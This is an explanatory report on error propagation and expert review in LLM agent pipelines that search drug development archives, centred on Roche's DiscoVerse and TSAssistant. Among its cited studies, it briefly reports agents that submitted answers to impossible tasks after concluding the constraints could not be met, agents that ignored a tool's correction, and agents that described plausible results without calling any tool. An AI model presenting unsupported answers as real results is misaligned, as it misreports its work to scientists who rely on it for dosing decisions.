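# Expert review and scientist-written schemas in LLM pipelines for drug development evidence

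## How the pipelines work and where people enter them

Bringing a new drug to patients typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion (Zheng, Koh and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models for drug discovery and development*). Over those years the developer builds up an archive of thousands of reports on studies in animals and people, often under project names that change as the work moves between teams. Drug companies have started to search these archives with LLM agents. An LLM agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and tools, and takes several steps to finish a task. Companies usually link several agents and ordinary programs into a pipeline, in which each step works on the output of earlier ones. The scientists who would once have read the reports themselves now write rules for the pipeline, check its output, or do both.

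On 30 September 2026, the trade news site BioPharma Dive published *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), about one such agent. The chemistry agent started from an ordinary question, whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, made a small error and kept going. Mukherjee worries about wrong answers becoming the basis for the next decision, since a small error can change which tools an agent calls and which evidence it uses. A chemist can correct a single bad lookup in a minute, but a bad lookup followed by ten further steps is much harder to find, because those steps may all have been done competently from a false premise.

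*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case in more detail. The task was to predict the main product of a reaction, check its written structure, and compute several properties from it. A conventional agent, whose model writes text piece by piece, predicted a faulty product, retried similar property queries without going back to the structure, and based its final answer on the uncorrected molecule. A second agent, whose model drafts a whole sequence and then refines it, corrected the product before computing anything. This is only one case, and it serves to promote the second kind of agent, but the first agent's failure is easy to recognise in document work.

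### The documents and what rests on them

An animal toxicology report covers one study of rats or dogs, usually with about three dose levels and a control group, and includes tables of body weights, blood tests and tissue findings. Toxicologists use these tables to determine the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), the highest dose in the study at which they saw no harmful effect. A clinical study report is the full account of one trial in people. An investigator's brochure summarizes the animal and human evidence for the doctors who run the trials, and the company revises it as results come in.

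The first human dose is the plainest example of a decision that rests on these documents. Under 2005 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for trials in healthy volunteers, the company converts the NOAEL to a human equivalent dose, which for a rat study means dividing by about 6.2, and then divides again by a safety factor, normally ten. Suppose rats received an invented compound at 5, 15 and 50 mg per kilogram a day, and the top dose damaged their livers. The NOAEL is 15, and the highest starting dose for a 60 kg volunteer comes to

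15 ÷ 6.2 ÷ 10 × 60 ≈ 15 mg.

If a pipeline reported 50 as the NOAEL, the same sum would give about 48 mg.

Toxicologists should catch that error, because they normally go back to the study before setting a dose, and the company has to submit the animal data in its investigational new drug application (IND), the US filing required before a new drug is given to people. People also use summaries for smaller decisions, such as which blood test to add to a trial, whether to repeat an old study, or whether a shelved compound deserves another look, and they may not go back to the original study for those.

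### One question, step by step

Suppose a scientist asks whether the invented compound harmed the liver in rats, and at what dose. Pipelines differ in their details, but a generic one has seven steps.

The pipeline begins with an agent that works out which compound, species and organ the scientist means and turns them into search terms or tool calls. The agent might match an old project code to a sister compound, in which case the retrieval step will return genuine reports on the wrong molecule even if it works correctly.

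*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the effect of this sort of slip on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. It compared clean runs with runs of the same tasks in which one argument of the first tool call had a wrong value in the right format, such as a related drug or another patient's identifier. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call went through without an error, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The overall rise was smaller partly because two of the models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, seldom made a valid call, so the wrong value could do little further harm. Both models are long superseded, and the test software withheld the tools' parameter lists from them, which helps explain why they did so badly even on clean runs. The percentages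 are therefore not a reliable guide to a pipeline of late 2026. The same problem can still occur with stronger models, because the next step has no reason to reject a wrong value in the right format.

Agents may also make the most errors in their first steps. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) analyses step-by-step records of AI science agents. Of the 116 runs that contained at least one error, 68.1% had their first error at the first tool call. The test set-up partly explains this, because a tool call was usually an agent's first substantive action.

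The next step is retrieval. Most document pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a document store and the model answers from the passages found. The search can miss a study because the report uses an earlier name for the compound, or because the finding is in a scanned table. If it returns the four-week rat study but misses the 26-week one, the filter that follows cannot flag the missing report, because it only sorts the passages retrieved. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, found the same weakness outside document search. For most of the tools, failures came mainly from partial gaps at the database's interface or in the wrapper code that connects it to the agent. When an agent treats an incomplete reply as sufficient evidence, it presents a limit of the tool as a scientific claim.

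Filtering removes passages that look irrelevant. A filter might drop the only relevant paragraph because the pathologist wrote "hepatocellular vacuolation" without using the word "liver". The extraction step then reports no finding, which is correct for the text it received.

Extraction turns the remaining passages into separate facts: species, dose, finding and severity. Mistakes here are often mistakes of scientific judgement, which are hard to spot because the output still looks normal. *TxBench-PP* (2026) includes a manual review of 1,834 failed agent runs on preclinical pharmacology tasks, by models including Grok 4.3. Most of these agents had looked at the data and done plausible analyses. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could assign, 71% were errors of method or calibration, such as a skipped quality check, a poor choice of statistics or a cutoff too loose for the decision.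 One agent used an experiment's phosphorylation data to answer a question about how cells break down proteins, when the supported answer lay in another set of measurements from the same experiment. Equivalent mistakes in the rat study would be reading the dose from the wrong group's table, or calling a mild swelling of liver cells harmful when the study's pathologist had judged it harmless.

The combining step merges facts from several studies into one answer and tends to lose their qualifications. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the choice of hospitals for a trial. One component reads the trial protocol correctly and another correctly fetches each site's past enrolment, but the hand-off between them leaves out the sites' current capacity or the age of the data, so the resulting ranking is misleading. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*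 (2026) describes a related fault, the "confidence inflation cascade", in which one step passes on a doubtful output and the next treats it as certain. In the liver example, "possible effect at 15 mg/kg, two animals" becomes "effect at 15 mg/kg", and the schema step records it that way.

A schema is a fixed list of fields, with definitions and allowed values, that an answer must fill. The typical error at this step is to fill a field that should stay empty. *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for agents, contains seven design tasks that no molecule can satisfy. Agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint could not be met. A pipeline can then check the output with a validator, a program that accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. The validator will reject the word "high" in a numeric field, but it will accept 50 in place of 15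 unless someone has written a rule that compares the number with the source. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), on agents that chain chemistry tools, explains that a call with a misspelled or mistyped argument returns an error message the agent can act on at its next turn, whereas a plausible wrong value passes into every later call that uses it.

The last step, drafting, turns the filled schema into prose. This step can easily overstate a finding, turning "no liver findings in the reports retrieved" into "no liver toxicity". The draft then goes to a human reader or into the archive, where a later search may retrieve that sentence as evidence. Provenance and grounding help a reader check the draft. Provenance is the record of which document and passage a statement came from, and grounding is the degree to which the sources support the statements. Grounding alone is not enough, because if the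 pipeline picked the wrong compound at the start, genuine reports can still fully support every sentence.

An error does not always survive to the end of a pipeline. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of false claims in chains of agents, the next agent at each hand-off can correct, preserve, weaken or amplify the claim. To correct it, the agent has to act on the evidence it has. In one *Crucible* run, a tool reported that a molecule proposed by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had the wrong formula. The agent still ranked that molecule first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put the candidate with the right formula second. The drug-discovery system described in *Mozi* (2026) does not leave that decision to the agent. It splits the work into stages, and the output of each stage must pass a quality gate before the next one starts. The paper gives the example of a poor initial choice of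 protein variant, which makes hours of later computation scientifically worthless.

### Where a person can step in

A gate can be a program or a human being. Engineers call a design human-in-the-loop when a person can correct, approve or stop the work before anyone uses it, and a review stage is a fixed point in the pipeline at which an expert or a program checks intermediate or final output. People can enter at six points:

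- Writing the schema. Before any question arrives, scientists decide which fields an answer needs, what each field means and which values it may hold. They might require the length of every study, or allow "not established" as a NOAEL.
- Clarifying the question. The pipeline pauses to ask which compound the scientist means, or whether "liver" includes the bile ducts.
- Approving the instructions. An expert reads the search plan or the prompt before the agents run it.
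- Checking a section. The expert corrects one part of the output, such as the animal liver findings, before later parts build on it.
- Checking the final draft. The expert reads the finished document, with or without the sources beside it.
- Auditing a sample. A reviewer draws perhaps fifty past answers at random and compares them with the original reports. This repairs few answers, but it does give the company an error rate.

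A scientist who writes a schema sets rules for every answer, including the thousands that no expert will read closely, but those rules cover only the mistakes the scientist thought of. Checking drafts may well reveal other problems, though only in the drafts that an expert reviews. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. Clarifying a question or approving instructions is closer to writing a schema, but applies only to a single run.

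The missing 26-week study shows how the two jobs differ. If a schema had a field for the length of each study, a toxicologist would see "4 weeks" and wonder where the longer study was. Without that field, someone reading a fluent final draft would have to remember that the longer study existed.

The reliability of a review also depends on what the reviewers can see. Without the record of what an agent did, they can agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way. Gurram had three people label 100 agent runs as right or wrong. They agreed closely, but they worked from short task descriptions that did not contain the true answer. On 18 runs, their majority verdict differed from that of a program that recomputed the correct values. The recomputed values supported the program's verdict in 16 of those runs and the annotators' in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent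 had called no tool and had only described a plausible result.

Burugupalli and colleagues, from AstraZeneca, the trial-services company IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, propose that companies treat human review as a control that itself needs validating. In their scheme, a company rates a system's risk before counting any safeguards, so having a reviewer cannot by itself make a risky use look safe. The 18 specialists they interviewed also thought that checking outputs in isolation was not enough, and wanted logs and provenance that let a reviewer reconstruct how the system reached an answer. Most of these people work for organisations with a stake in such systems, so their unwillingness to assume that reviewers are effective is more striking.

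### Precision, recall and specificity

Finding out whether a rule or a reviewer helps requires counting errors, usually with a table like the one below. The numbers are invented. Suppose scientists ask a pipeline 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about whether the archive records a certain side effect for a certain compound. The correct answer is yes for 100 of them.

| | Archive records the effect | Archive does not | Total |
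|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline answers "yes" | 95 | 180 | 275 |
| Pipeline answers "no" | 5 | 720 | 725 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of facts in the sources that the system finds (95 of 100, or 95%). Specificity is the share of cases with nothing to find that the system correctly identifies as such (720 of 900, or 80%). Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct (95 of 275, or about 35%).

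So a company could truthfully advertise a pipeline that finds 95% of recorded side effects, even though nearly two out of three of its "yes" answers would be wrong. Recall ignores the false alarms, which are in the right-hand column. The rarer the side effect, the lower the precision. If the archive recorded the effect for 500 of the 1,000 questions, the same recall and specificity would give 475 correct and 100 false "yes" answers, a precision of 83%. With only 100 true cases, specificity would have to reach almost 99% before nine in ten "yes" answers were right. Most compounds do not have most side effects, so questions about safety tend to have few true cases, as in the first table.

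Developers often have good reason to favour recall, since a missed liver signal can hurt someone, while a false alarm mostly takes up an expert's time. But recall alone is not enough, because a pipeline that answered "yes" to everything would have perfect recall. Specificity is the figure most often missing, partly because it requires a countable set of cases with nothing to find. Yes-or-no questions provide such a set, but there is no natural count of the findings that a report leaves out, so evaluations of pipelines that list every finding in a report usually report only precision and recall.

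All three measures also depend on someone deciding which answers were correct. Gurram scored 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. The model scored 63.4% on a crude text match against the stored reference answers, but 5.6% when a program checked which tools the agent had called and whether its figures matched what those tools returned.

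## Roche's DiscoVerse: a schema library written with scientists

DiscoVerse is a pipeline that the Swiss drug company Roche built to search its records on 180 drug molecules (Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025). Roche has abandoned many of these molecules, and the records show what went wrong, but the right page can be hard to find. The company's scientists want to work backwards from what happened in patients to the animal and laboratory evidence, an approach they call reverse translation. For example, a toxicologist choosing doses for a new animal study might want to know how high an earlier team went with a similar compound and why it stopped there. Scientists and project leads helped write the schemas that DiscoVerse fills in, and Roche experts have scored its answers to seven questions.

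### The archive and the agents

The archive holds 15,762 PDF files from more than four decades, with about 10,000 pages per molecule. It includes animal and clinical study reports, investigator's brochures, meeting minutes and project presentations. Some of the older files are scans, so a model that reads images first turns the pages into text, keeping headings and tables. A program then cuts the text into passages of 512 words, which overlap by 64 words and do not break in the middle of a section. Each passage carries labels, including the drug's identifier and the stage of the study. Roche files a document about several molecules under every one of them, which keeps it findable but means a search on one drug can return a table about another.

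A classification agent first labels the question as being about animal and laboratory work, trials in people, company strategy or a mixture. It also matches the question to one or more types in the schema library. If the model fails at this, a rule-based classifier takes over. The system then splits the question into narrower ones and sends them to the Preclinical, Clinical and Strategic branches.

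Within a branch, a Search Agent runs two searches that match passages by meaning and one that matches exact words, and pools the results. A Review Agent keeps a passage only if a separate ranking model scores its relevance above 0.7 and the language model also judges it relevant. If gaps remain, the Review Agent can send the question back for another search. A Research Agent then writes a short finding from the remaining passages, using a prompt tailored to its branch.

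A Supervisor Agent merges the branches' findings into one answer. When a branch finds nothing, the answer can include a note that no information was available, so that the reader does not mistake missing information for evidence that there was no problem. The Taxonomy Agent then maps the findings onto the schema's fields. The scientist gets a prose answer and a filled template, both traceable to the source documents.

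Zheng and colleagues call DiscoVerse a human-in-the-loop assistant. People write the schemas and check the finished answer, but the published workflow does not pause in between for anyone to approve the search or the evidence.

### What a library entry holds

A schema library is a collection of schemas, one for each type of question, written with the scientists who ask those questions. Entries in Roche's library have four parts: a description of the question type, rules for recognising and routing such questions, a list of the evidence an answer needs, and a template for the output. An invented entry for blood toxicity in animals might look like this:

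| Part of the entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Question type | Does the compound harm blood cells or bone marrow in animals? |
| Routing rules | Use for questions about anaemia, low platelets, low white cells or bone marrow; send to the Preclinical branch |
| Required evidence | Species, dose, length of study, cells affected, whether they recovered after dosing stopped |
| Output template | One row per species: yes, no or not studied; the evidence; the source |

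The routing rules matter because scientists do not always use the library's terms in their questions. Someone who asks whether a compound lowered platelets in dogs needs this entry, even if they never mention toxicity. Most of the expertise is in the list of evidence. Without it, a model might report only that red cells fell, but a toxicologist would also want to know at what dose, after how many weeks, and whether the count recovered.

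Roche's ninth test question is whether a drug is toxic to the blood and, if so, in which animal species and in humans, with the preclinical and clinical evidence listed separately. Because this question spans several parts of the library, DiscoVerse joins the relevant schemas into a single template. Suppose the invented compound from the liver example lowered platelets in dogs at 50 mg/kg, had no effect on the blood of rats, and left blood counts unchanged in a trial of 24 volunteers. The classification agent would match the question to the entry above and to a similar one for humans. The Preclinical branch would search the animal reports for blood counts, and the Clinical branch would search the trial report. The Taxonomy Agent would then fill in one row each for dogs (yes, at 50 mg/kg), rats (no) and humans (no change in 24 volunteers).

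Each part of the joined template keeps its own provenance, so a reader can trace the dog finding without going through the clinical sources. If the scientist had also asked whether Roche dropped the compound because of blood toxicity, the template would also include the discontinuation fields, and the Strategic branch would search for the decision.

Fixed fields also make answers easier to compare. With one row per species, a scientist can look across 180 compounds and see where results in rats and dogs differ, which would be hard to do with 180 paragraphs.

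However, the Taxonomy Agent works at the end of the pipeline, which limits what the fields can do. If a Research Agent has already described a monkey dose as a human one, the Taxonomy Agent has to detect and correct the mistake. The library's lists of evidence would help more if the Research Agents also used them, but Zheng and colleagues do not make clear whether they do.

### Seven questions, scored by experts

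Roche's toxicology project leaders and safety scientists helped choose nine questions that they routinely ask about discontinued drugs. DiscoVerse answered all nine for each molecule, and scientists then compared the answers to seven of them with the original sources. A correct value counted as a true positive, and a correct statement that the information was absent counted as a true negative. Every agent ran on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since superseded.

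| Question | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Wrong positive answers (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: First dose in humans | 90.9% | 87.1% | 100% | 76.1% | 17 of 132 |
| Q2: Route of administration in humans | 88.5% | 84.4% | 100% | 69.6% | 21 of 135 |
| Q3: Highest dose in repeated-dose Phase I or in Phase II trials | 85.2% | 78.9% | 100% | 67.1% | 27 of 128 |
| Q4: Highest dose with severe adverse events | 92.4% | 84.9% | 98.6% | 88.3% | 13 of 86 |
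| Q5: Dose that worked in patients | 88.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 84.0% | 20 of 70 |
| Q6: Treatment regimen | 94.3% | 90.8% | 100% | 86.8% | 7 of 76 |
| Q7: Margin of safety | 86.8% | 81.4% | 100% | 68.6% | 16 of 86 |

Zheng and colleagues published only percentages. The counts in the last column are the whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to a total as close as possible to 180 answers. The totals for the seven questions still range from 121 to 186, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain why these totals differ from the number of molecules.

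On these counts, 121 of the 713 positive answers were wrong, or about one in six. The designers had classed the first human dose as simple fact retrieval and the treatment regimen as one of the most complex questions, because the answer has to combine dose, frequency and duration. DiscoVerse nevertheless had higher precision on the regimen. Its errors seem to depend less on how many facts a question needs than on how easily one kind of fact is mistaken for another.

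For one drug, the pipeline reported the first human dose as 100 mg/kg, given by mouth through a tube to cynomolgus monkeys. The correct answer was that the documents gave no human dose, because they described dosing only in monkeys. Although the wrong answer included the species, no later step caught the contradiction.

For another drug, DiscoVerse reported that healthy volunteers had received a single oral dose of 0.75 mg/kg. The company planned to give this dose, but nobody had taken the drug yet. The mistake is understandable because documents written before a trial can describe its volunteers, dose and route in as much detail as a report written afterwards. Sometimes only the date or the tense of a verb shows that the trial has not happened.

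The same confusion produced wrong answers about the route of administration. GPT-4.1 could sometimes tell a plan from an event, though. For one drug, the pipeline correctly answered that nobody had taken it and that the oral route was only intended.

Answering the question about the highest dose requires distinguishing two kinds of early trial. In a single ascending dose trial, each volunteer takes the drug once, and later groups take more. In a multiple ascending dose trial, volunteers take it repeatedly, so the drug can build up in the body and cause harm that one dose would not. DiscoVerse gave 40 mg as the highest dose of one drug in a multiple-dose trial, but volunteers had received that amount only in a single-dose trial. A scientist who relied on the answer might think that repeated 40 mg doses had a safety record in people. For another drug, apparently a gene therapy, DiscoVerse reported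 a dose of 1.29 trillion virus particles per eye from a multiple-dose study, but that study was preclinical.

Other answers had the right study but the wrong details. One gave 30 minutes as the length of every infusion, although low doses took five. Another reported that exposure in rats at the NOAEL was no higher than in humans, which would leave no margin of safety. The experts found a rat NOAEL of 150 mg/kg and margins of 16 and 97 times the peak level in human blood. This mistake would make a compound look more dangerous than it was and might lead someone to abandon a usable drug.

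### Why recall is almost perfect

Recall was 100% on six of the seven questions and 98.6% on the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pipeline rarely misses relevant items, but the high recall is partly due to how they counted.

The main table of scoring rules does not define a false negative for the questions on the first human dose, the highest dose and the dose with severe adverse events. This is probably a mistake in the table and not the reason for the high recall. If false negatives could not be recorded, recall on those questions would always be 100%, but the appendix defines a false negative for all seven questions, and the experts recorded one for the question on severe adverse events.

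How the experts score wrong values matters more, and the table and the appendix describe this the same way. If a document gives the correct dose and the pipeline reports a different one, the experts count a false positive. They count a false negative only if the pipeline misses information that is in the document. A wrong dose therefore lowers precision but not recall, even though the scientist still does not have the right dose.

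Other evaluations count this differently. If a system labels a patient's name as the doctor's, for example, *Document Understanding for Healthcare Referrals* (2023) counts both a false positive and a false negative for the patient's name, because the system has found a wrong value and the true one is still missing. The rule comes from MUC-5, a 1993 evaluation of information extraction. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro among other models on pathology reports, counts some choices of the wrong field as false negatives.

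*ExtractBench* (July 2026), a set of tests for extracting data from business documents, has stricter scoring rules. A wrong value counts against both precision and recall, and a correctly empty field counts in favour of both. If these rules were applied to DiscoVerse, with each answer treated as one field, recall on every question would equal accuracy, which ranged from 85% to 94%.

Under the more usual definition of recall, the effect depends on how many false positives were for drugs whose answer was in the documents, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. If the documents contained the correct dose for ten of the 27 false positives on the highest dose, for example, recall would be 101 of 111, or 91%. Specificity would rise from 67% to 76%, because those ten drugs would no longer count as cases with nothing to find. The published figures may thus overstate recall and understate specificity.

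The published examples suggest that this matters more for some questions than others. For the first human dose, the route and the highest dose, the example false positives come from drugs with no correct value to report, so the near-perfect recall on those questions may be about right. But the wrong infusion time and the wrong rat margin replaced information that the documents contained.

Studies that the pipeline never retrieved are even harder to count. According to the appendix, the experts compared each output with its source document and accepted "not available" as correct if the text provided did not contain the information. Showing that a fact is missing from the whole archive would mean searching about 10,000 pages for each molecule, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe such a search. If DiscoVerse missed the only report that gave a human dose, its answer of "not available" could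 still be counted as a true negative. About 440 answers were counted this way. Most may well be right, but the evaluation gives little information about whether DiscoVerse missed relevant studies, which is the error that would worry a toxicologist most.

The scores for severe adverse events also depend heavily on how the experts labelled each error. They labelled one answer a false positive because it gave a dose of 250 µg/kg but left out several severe events at that dose, including a shortage of white blood cells. Another answer gave a dose of 45 mg/kg but left out severe wasting and fluid around the heart, and they labelled it a false negative, apparently the only one in the evaluation. Since both answers named a dose and missed events that occurred at it, reviewers could easily have given them the same label. The authors don't report how often their reviewers agreed.

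### How many of the errors were hallucinations

Zheng and colleagues write that the false positives are "not hallucinations but failures of contextual understanding". Later they say only that this was mainly the case, and their examples include a hallucinated adverse event. In an answer about the effective dose, DiscoVerse reported that capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from small blood vessels, had prevented doses above 0.25 mg/kg. The experts noted that the report did not mention the syndrome.

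Even that example is uncertain. The answer that left out the white-cell shortage also concerned an intravenous drug at 250 micrograms per kilogram and also named capillary leak syndrome, but the experts objected only to the events it left out. The drug names are hidden in the list, so these may be two different compounds. If they are the same one, the pipeline could have taken the syndrome from a genuine document other than the report used for checking.

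Another error may be worse than its label suggests. DiscoVerse reported that 200–400 mg of a drug twice a day, or 600–1,000 mg once a day, had cut hepatitis B virus DNA in the blood by a factor of roughly 500 to 1,600 after 28 days. The experts replied that nobody had yet tested whether the drug worked in humans, and the error is listed as confusion between preclinical and clinical data. But daily doses in plain milligrams and a median decline after four weeks look like results from patients. The figures may have come from a trial of another drug or from a forecast, or the model may have made them up. Readers can't tell which, because the published example doesn't include the source passage.

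The share of errors that count as hallucinations also depends on the definition. A different benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (February 2026), counts any value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination, which would include both the monkey dose and the planned dose. Zheng and colleagues use the word only for content with no basis in the source.

Their distinction is still useful to someone checking an answer. An invented adverse event has no source passage, so a reviewer who follows the link should find no support for it. The link for a monkey dose leads to a real page with the same number, and a hurried reviewer may see the match and miss the word "monkeys".

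### The questions without scores

Two of the nine questions, why Roche discontinued a drug (Q8) and whether a drug was toxic to the blood (Q9), have no scores. Zheng and colleagues explain that the original project leads have left, and that the real reason for a decision was often never written down, with the evidence for it scattered across reports, figures and protocol amendments. Some key documents are also missing or incomplete.

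These are good reasons for leaving out the question about discontinuation. Minutes might record that a project ended for "strategic" reasons when everyone was worried about liver toxicity. The reasons are weaker for the question about blood toxicity, because study reports do record blood counts, and missing documents also affect the seven scored questions. The experts could have scored part of the answer, such as whether the animal study reports showed an effect in each species. This would have been valuable because the blood question demands the most of the schemas. Its answer must cover several species and two phases of research in a prescribed layout. The paper illustrates this with one filled template but gives no error rate.

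Zheng and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, leaving the scores unchanged and adding three uses of DiscoVerse at Roche. One sorts the discontinued drugs by the main reason for stopping. It attributes 22.9% to safety problems in preclinical work, 21.8% to strategy, 17.6% to a lack of efficacy in patients and 11.7% to safety problems in patients. The authors considered answers to this same question impossible to score consistently, so the percentages may be useful as a rough overview of the archive but should not serve as a measurement of why Roche's drugs fail.

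A second use compares two NOAELs from studies of pregnant animals, one for the mothers and one for the embryos:

relative sensitivity ratio = maternal NOAEL ÷ embryo-fetal NOAEL.

A ratio above 1 means that the drug harmed embryos at doses their mothers tolerated, which suggests that it damages embryos directly. If the maternal NOAEL were 50 mg/kg and the embryo-fetal one 15 mg/kg, the ratio would be 3.3. If the pipeline put 15 in both fields, the ratio would be 1 and would no longer suggest direct damage. DiscoVerse extracted these pairs across all 180 molecules, but the paper reports no error rate for them. The closest evidence comes from the question on margins of safety, which also relies on NOAELs and where 16 of 86 positive answers were wrong.

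The remaining use is tracing liver damage in patients back to the animal and laboratory studies. For one molecule, tests on small clusters of human liver cells had shown a hazard that no animal species could have revealed. The lack of an error rate matters less for this use because a specialist can check each compound's results against their sources.

There is little outside evidence about DiscoVerse. *Beyond SMILES* (2026), a review of agent systems for drug discovery, rates DiscoVerse's features but not the correctness of its answers. It also notes that the design relies on the infrastructure and data of a large drug company. Since the archive is confidential, outsiders would need Roche's permission to repeat the evaluation.

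### What the schema library adds

None of the results isolates the effect of the schema library. Zheng and colleagues ran every agent on the same model to separate the architecture's contribution from the model's, but they tested only one architecture. They did not test the system without the library or with a single agent. The schemas might account for much of DiscoVerse's accuracy, or a plain request for the dose and its source might have worked as well.

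It is also unclear how much the scores reflect the schemas. DiscoVerse produced a prose answer and a structured one for each question, and the authors do not specify which the experts judged. The published examples of errors are all in prose, so they don't show whether the Taxonomy Agent put the monkey dose in a field for human doses or left that field empty. A proper test would run the same questions with and without the library and have experts score both sets of filled templates without knowing which was which.

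Without such a test, the errors are some guide to what better fields could do. A species field that allowed only "human" for a first human dose would expose the monkey error, if a program or a person acted on the mismatch. DiscoVerse may not need the model to fill this field, because each passage already has a label for the stage of its study, and a program could copy that label next to the dose. The label can also be wrong, but it would at least come from a separate step.

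Roche has since used this kind of separation to test the consistency of a different system, *TSAssistant* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which drafts safety assessments of drug targets. The test divides each finding into the observation and the species, because the same effect can mean different things for human risk depending on the animal.

A dosing status field with the values "planned" and "administered" would address the 0.75 mg/kg error and make the answer more useful. The correct answer to the current question is that no human dose is available. With the extra field, the pipeline could report that Roche planned to start at 0.75 mg/kg, which would be useful to someone who wants to revive the compound. The entry should also require the source's date, because an early investigator's brochure may list a dose as planned when a later report shows that volunteers received it.

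A field for trial design could separate single from repeated dosing in the same way. For treatment regimens, a row for each dose group would leave room for both the 5-minute and the 30-minute infusions. For margins of safety, the template could have separate fields for the exposure at the NOAEL and the exposure in humans, and a program could divide the first by the second. That would prevent arithmetic errors, though a wrong NOAEL would still give a wrong margin.

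The question about severe adverse events first needs a clearer definition. In clinical trials, a "serious" event has an outcome such as death or a stay in hospital, while "severe" describes intensity, usually grade 3 or higher on a five-grade scale. SAE usually means serious adverse event, but Roche's question uses it for severe ones. In the answer about 250 micrograms per kilogram, the pipeline listed mild fevers, one of which had put a patient in hospital, and left out grade 3 events that the experts expected. It may have been looking for serious events instead. Separate fields for grade and outcome would remove the ambiguity for both the pipeline and human readers.

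If the published examples are typical, fields for species, dosing status and trial design would address most of the errors on the first three questions, which account for 65 of the 121 false positives. This is an upper limit, because a model that reports a plan as an event in a sentence can also tick "administered" in a field. A required field can even add errors if it pushes the model to choose a value when the source gives none, as happened with the impossible design tasks in *Crucible*. The allowed values should therefore include "not tested in humans" and "not stated". Unless a program enforces the list, the model may still return other values.

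Better fields would help less with omissions. A template can require a list of severe events, but it can't show that the model found only five of seven. It can require a source for capillary leak syndrome, but someone still has to read that source to check whether it mentions the syndrome. For a discontinued project, the model can enter "strategic" as the main reason even if that is wrong, and the person who could correct it may have left Roche twenty years ago.

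## Roche's TSAssistant: expert review section by section

In DiscoVerse, experts write the schemas and check the finished answers, but nobody intervenes while the agents work. Roche's TSAssistant, which drafts target safety assessments, lets experts correct a long report one section at a time. These assessments examine the harm that could come from acting on the protein a drug targets. In their June 2026 paper on the system, Zheng and colleagues report four evaluations, including one of what happens when an expert asks for a revision.

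### What a target safety assessment covers

Companies assess a target when deciding whether to work on it, often before anyone has made a compound. This was already becoming standard practice in 2016, according to *ToxReporter*, a paper on a web tool that flags a gene's possible risks, but it required slow searches through many databases. The assessment matters because 25% of the drug programmes that end in Phase I or II do so because of safety findings in patients, according to *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*. Some side effects come from the target itself, so a better molecule aimed at the same protein would cause them too.

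Suppose a company wants to block an enzyme. Its toxicologists would look at what happens to people and mice that lack a working gene for the enzyme, which tissues make it, and how closely the animal versions resemble the human one. They would also look at the effects of existing drugs against the same target and at adverse events in clinical trials. Much of this evidence is public. *Open Targets Platform* describes one of TSAssistant's sources, which lists known safety events for targets and links genetic variants to drug reactions. The assessment also helps the company choose animals for later studies, since a dog study is of little use if the dog's enzyme works differently from the human one.

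### How the agents write a draft

The user enters a gene or protein and can add the disease and the type of drug. An orchestrating agent then divides the work. Each Research Subagent searches for evidence on one topic and writes a section with citations. Synthesis Subagents combine the finished sections into an overall risk assessment without running their own searches.

Three layers of instructions steer these agents:

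| Layer | What it sets | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Roles, coordination and the structure of the output, the same for every target | Write the genetics section before the risk assessment |
| Domain skill modules | How to research, weigh evidence and write for one section | Give human variants more weight than mouse findings |
| Runtime user instructions | The needs of one project | Patients will inhale this drug, so look closely at the lungs |

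The separation lets a toxicologist improve the genetics module without changing the code or prompts that coordinate the agents. User instructions take priority over the other two layers. This makes the system flexible, but a hasty instruction for one project can override a rule that experts wrote carefully.

Zheng and colleagues call prompts "soft constraints", because a model usually follows them but may not. They therefore put many of the analyses into code. To compare two protein sequences, for example, an agent calls a program that always does the comparison the same way. Other programs gather data from several databases or apply fixed rules for accepting a result. Every record the programs return includes an identifier and its provenance.

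More programs, called execution hooks, run before, during and after each agent's work. Before an agent starts, they give it short summaries of the earlier sections it needs. While it works, they check each new record for contradictions with the evidence so far. After it finishes, they check whether the retrieved evidence supports the citations, and summarize the section for later agents.

The citation check relies on natural-language inference, in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. The code can guarantee that the check runs, but the model's verdict can still be wrong. Compressing a finding into a summary can also drop its qualifications. The paper does not report how many bad citations or contradictions the hooks catch.

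### Why experts review sections

An expert can edit a section directly, add information, upload a source, or send the section back to its agent with a request. The system keeps earlier exchanges in memory, so the expert does not have to repeat the background. It also gradually adapts its searches and prompts to the team's corrections.

According to Zheng and colleagues, experts should review individual sections as well as the complete report, because the synthesis would otherwise build on a section's errors before an expert had a chance to object. For example, researchers often study a target in knockout mice, which lack a working copy of its gene. Suppose the genetics section on the invented enzyme wrongly states that these mice develop kidney failure. The Synthesis Subagents would probably rank kidney damage among the main risks, and they would be unlikely to discover the mistake because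 they do no searches.

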